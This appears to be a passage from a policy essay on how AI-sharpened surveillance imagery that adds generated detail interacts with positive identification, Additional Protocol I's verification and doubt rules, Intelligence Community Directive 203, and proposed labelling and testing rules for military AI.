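American forces must have positive identification before they attack. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage defines it as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. In fast-moving operations, joint targeting doctrine places identification in the "fix" step, when staff establish what a possible target is and where it is. Rules for a particular operation can set a higher standard.

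No public text defines reasonable certainty as a numerical probability. The hypothetical analyst who counted the prior twice put the chance of a launcher at 77% when it should have been 25%. A commander who took reasonable certainty to mean at least 75% would have approved the strike on the first figure and rejected it on the second. The standard sets how confident a commander must be, so it offers little protection when that confidence is unwarranted. The officers who ordered the Kabul strike, for example, wrongly believed they knew what was in the car.

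The definition of positive identification in American doctrine on air and missile defence would work better here. Under it, identification is derived from observing and analysing the target's characteristics, by visual recognition, electronic signals or other "physics-based" techniques. This covers a launch tube that reflected light into the camera but not one that the network added, because the added tube is not a characteristic of the target. An officer could use this definition to argue that generated detail can never count towards identification. But it was written for identifying aircraft and missiles, and nobody seems to have applied it to enhanced pictures.

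### Verification and doubt in Additional Protocol I

The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

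This duty applies to the picture much more directly than the rules on human judgment do. Verification means finding out what is there, which a staff cannot do by checking a sharpened picture only against itself. Britain and several other states understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Opening the original file takes perhaps a minute, and asking the analyst whether anyone enhanced the picture takes seconds. It is hard to argue that either is infeasible when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. The argument is easier to make during a firefight, with live video that the camera has already sharpened.

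The duty still depends on somebody knowing there is something to check, and a commander who receives a normal-looking picture has no particular reason to ask for another version.

Article 50 deals with doubt about people, and Article 52 with doubt about objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat the person as a civilian and presume that the object is not contributing to military action. The versions that different states accept are not quite the same:

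| Text | When the protection applies |
|---|---|
| Protocol, Articles 50 and 52 | In case of doubt |
| British statement on Article 50 | If substantial doubt remains after assessing the information reasonably available, and without overriding a commander's duty to protect troops |
| US Law of War Manual, 2023 revision | Unless information available at the time indicates a military objective |

All three rules have the same weakness when an image contains false detail. The presumption protects the people in a vehicle as long as the attacker has doubts, and a launch tube that looks sharp in the image removes those doubts. Under the American wording, the tube could even count as the information that indicates a military objective. The 25% analyst would have had to hold back under any of these rules. The 77% analyst has a better case for going ahead, at least under the British and American versions,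 although the sensor recorded the same data in both cases.

Lawyers could fix this without amending the treaty if they interpreted it as basing doubt on what the sensor recorded, so that generated detail neither raises nor lowers it. I think this interpretation best fits the articles' purpose, which is to stop people being killed on a guess. No government appears to have adopted it publicly.

#### Which states are bound

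More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain and most other NATO members. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Iran also signed without ratifying, and Israel did not sign. So although Article 52 names schools, it did not bind any of the three states as a treaty rule when the missiles hit Minab.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, regards the duty to verify targets as customary law that binds every state. The United States disputes some of the ICRC's methods for identifying customary law but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

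The treatment of doubt about civilian status has been more contentious. Until 2023, the Pentagon denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It dropped that position in the July 2023 revision and told commanders to presume protection unless they had information to the contrary. The manual is the department's own account of the law, so a later administration can change it again. A separate July 2020 directive requiring American forces to follow the law of war was still on the official list in August 2026.

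#### An honest mistake

Courts judge commanders on what they knew at the time. The standard example is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948, holding that the situation as it appeared to him could justify the destruction, even though he was wrong.

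A commander misled by a sharpened picture would have a similar defence, provided that relying on the picture was reasonable. This is fair to the commander but fits awkwardly with American AI policy. The official who spoke to NOTUS insisted that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, likewise note that NSPM-11 places accountability within the military and not with outside regulators. If the commander reasonably trusted the analyst, and the analyst reasonably trusted the supplier's picture, there may be nobody to blame even though everyone in the chain is formally responsible.

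Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only informs a targeting decision. If it does, the people who buy an enhancement tool would have to check what false detail it adds before any commander sees its output.

### Intelligence standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, sets standards for American intelligence analysts' reports and comes closer to addressing manufactured certainty than anything in the law of war. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. A source's quality depends partly on technical aspects of how the information was collected.

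These rules seem demanding enough when applied to a sharpened picture. Detail from a network's prior is an assumption about what lorries and launchers usually look like. An analyst who reports a generated launch tube as an observation has mixed an assumption into the evidence, which the directive is meant to prevent.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms: "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Counting the prior twice would move the imaginary launcher from "unlikely" to "likely", two steps up the scale. The commander would then read a correctly formatted sentence that overstates the probability.

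The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Confidence reflects how good the basis for a judgment is, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. A careful report on the lorry might read: "The vehicle is unlikely to be a launcher. We have low confidence in this judgment because the vehicle's rear is blurred in the original, and software generated the tube visible in the attached picture."

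Directive 203 helps only to a limited extent. It governs analytic reports, and a line typed into a chat window during live video probably does not count as one. In Uruzgan, the messages that mattered were sent by chat and radio. Analysts can also describe a source's quality only as far as the supplier has disclosed it. Airbus calls the model behind its 15 cm pictures "non-generative", so an analyst could repeat that description in good faith and comply fully with the directive.

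### Must a label follow the picture?

None of these public texts appears to mention generative enhancement or sharpened imagery. The Protocol and the 2015 directive predate the technology. NSPM-11 and the January strategy are recent enough to have covered it, but they deal with AI in general. NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex, which may be more specific.

The British doctrine note on ISR comes closest to setting a rule on the subject. It requires disseminated information to accurately reflect what the sensor observed. An officer could reasonably read this as a ban on sharing generated detail as if the sensor had recorded it.

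NGA's "machine-generated" label is for products that no person has touched. That makes sense for a report that software wrote by itself, but it works poorly for enhanced images. If an analyst opens a sharpened image, circles a launch tube that the software generated and writes "launcher", the label no longer applies because a person has touched the product. The reader would get less warning, although the tube is just as false. A label for enhanced images would have to describe how the pixels were produced, rather than whether a person had handled the image.

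American and NATO forces already exchange satellite pictures in a file format called NITF, which has an extension for recording processing such as sharpening or magnification. The extension was designed for conventional processing, but adding a field for AI-generated detail would be a modest change. The difficulty is that a screenshot taken for a briefing slide does not include this record.

A one-line rule could deal with that by requiring any picture shown to the person who approves a strike to carry the words "contains generated detail" and a reference to the original. No public American, British or NATO text seems to require this. The label might not change decisions, since people at Minab reportedly went ahead despite a warning about the age of the data. But it would make the duty to verify harder to overlook and weaken the claim that a commander had no reason to ask about the picture.

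### Speed and the case for AI support

Commanders have serious reasons to want fast AI support. A mobile launcher may be in view for only minutes, and if a commander waits for a perfect picture, its missile may kill soldiers or destroy a city block. War on the Rocks stresses that in a war in the Indo-Pacific, American forces may have to fight without reliable communications, which would prevent them from sending each picture home for a second opinion. According to The Cove, the time available to authorise a strike can be only seconds.

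Supporters of enhancement can also argue from Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, since enhancement may be feasible. Suppose that analysts mistake 8 of every 100 civilian lorries for launchers when they use the original pictures, but only 5 when they use an enhancement tool, even though the tool's false detail causes 2 of those 5 errors. A commander who refused the tool would attack 3 more civilian lorries in every 100. With figures like these, a ban would be difficult to defend, and a commander might even have a duty to use the tool.

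I find this argument persuasive, but it depends entirely on the figures, and nobody has published any for military vehicles. The same reasoning would count against a tool that raised the figure from 8 to 11. It also doesn't favour showing the enhanced picture alone over showing both versions together, which would keep most of the benefit and let the analyst see where the tube came from.

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. It has not called for a ban on AI that only supports human decisions. For these systems, it argues that people must still make the legal judgments and need enough time to question the system's output, and it warns of the danger of automation bias. It also points out that slowing down can protect civilians, because people may walk into or out of a target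 area while the attacker waits.

Militaries and humanitarian lawyers are closer on enhanced imagery than on autonomous weapons. Pilots who need an answer in seconds and Red Cross lawyers who want more time would both benefit from knowing in advance which details the software tends to invent. Because testing provides that knowledge, the 2026 disputes over testing matter more to this problem than the debate over keeping a human in the loop.

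Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Secretary in June to ask what would offset the risks if a revised directive compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to want weapons that work. That trust is reasonable for missiles, because people can see when one misses, but users get no such sign when an image is wrong but plausible.

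### From the page to the operations room

Doctrine can establish what a force requires, but it is poor evidence of what the force does. For American AI rules, there is little other evidence. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through its reviews.

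The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for measures to prevent the misidentification of targets, including by countering confirmation bias, and a 2023 instruction made the wider policy permanent. The Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memo from June, still lists that instruction among its references. So the instruction was formally in effect more than three months after Minab, but the citation doesn't show whether anyone at Central Command followed it on the morning of the strike.

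The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for checking that autonomous and AI-enabled systems work in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would leave it with more work and less money if both were adopted.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. This should cover image-enhancement networks, which are AI models, unless the framework's drafters consider only chatbots. NSPM-11 ordered common testing methods by early October and a training curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do. That curriculum could include a lesson on false detail.

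The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further than the existing directive by requiring systems to record the data and logic used to select targets, and by creating a central store of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, the bill's prospects were uncertain.

If "target selection data" is defined to include the original sensor image, investigators could compare it with the enhanced version after a mistaken strike and find within minutes a launch tube that the enhancement had added. If the definition covers only the picture the operator saw, the record would show a launcher and the strike would look justified.
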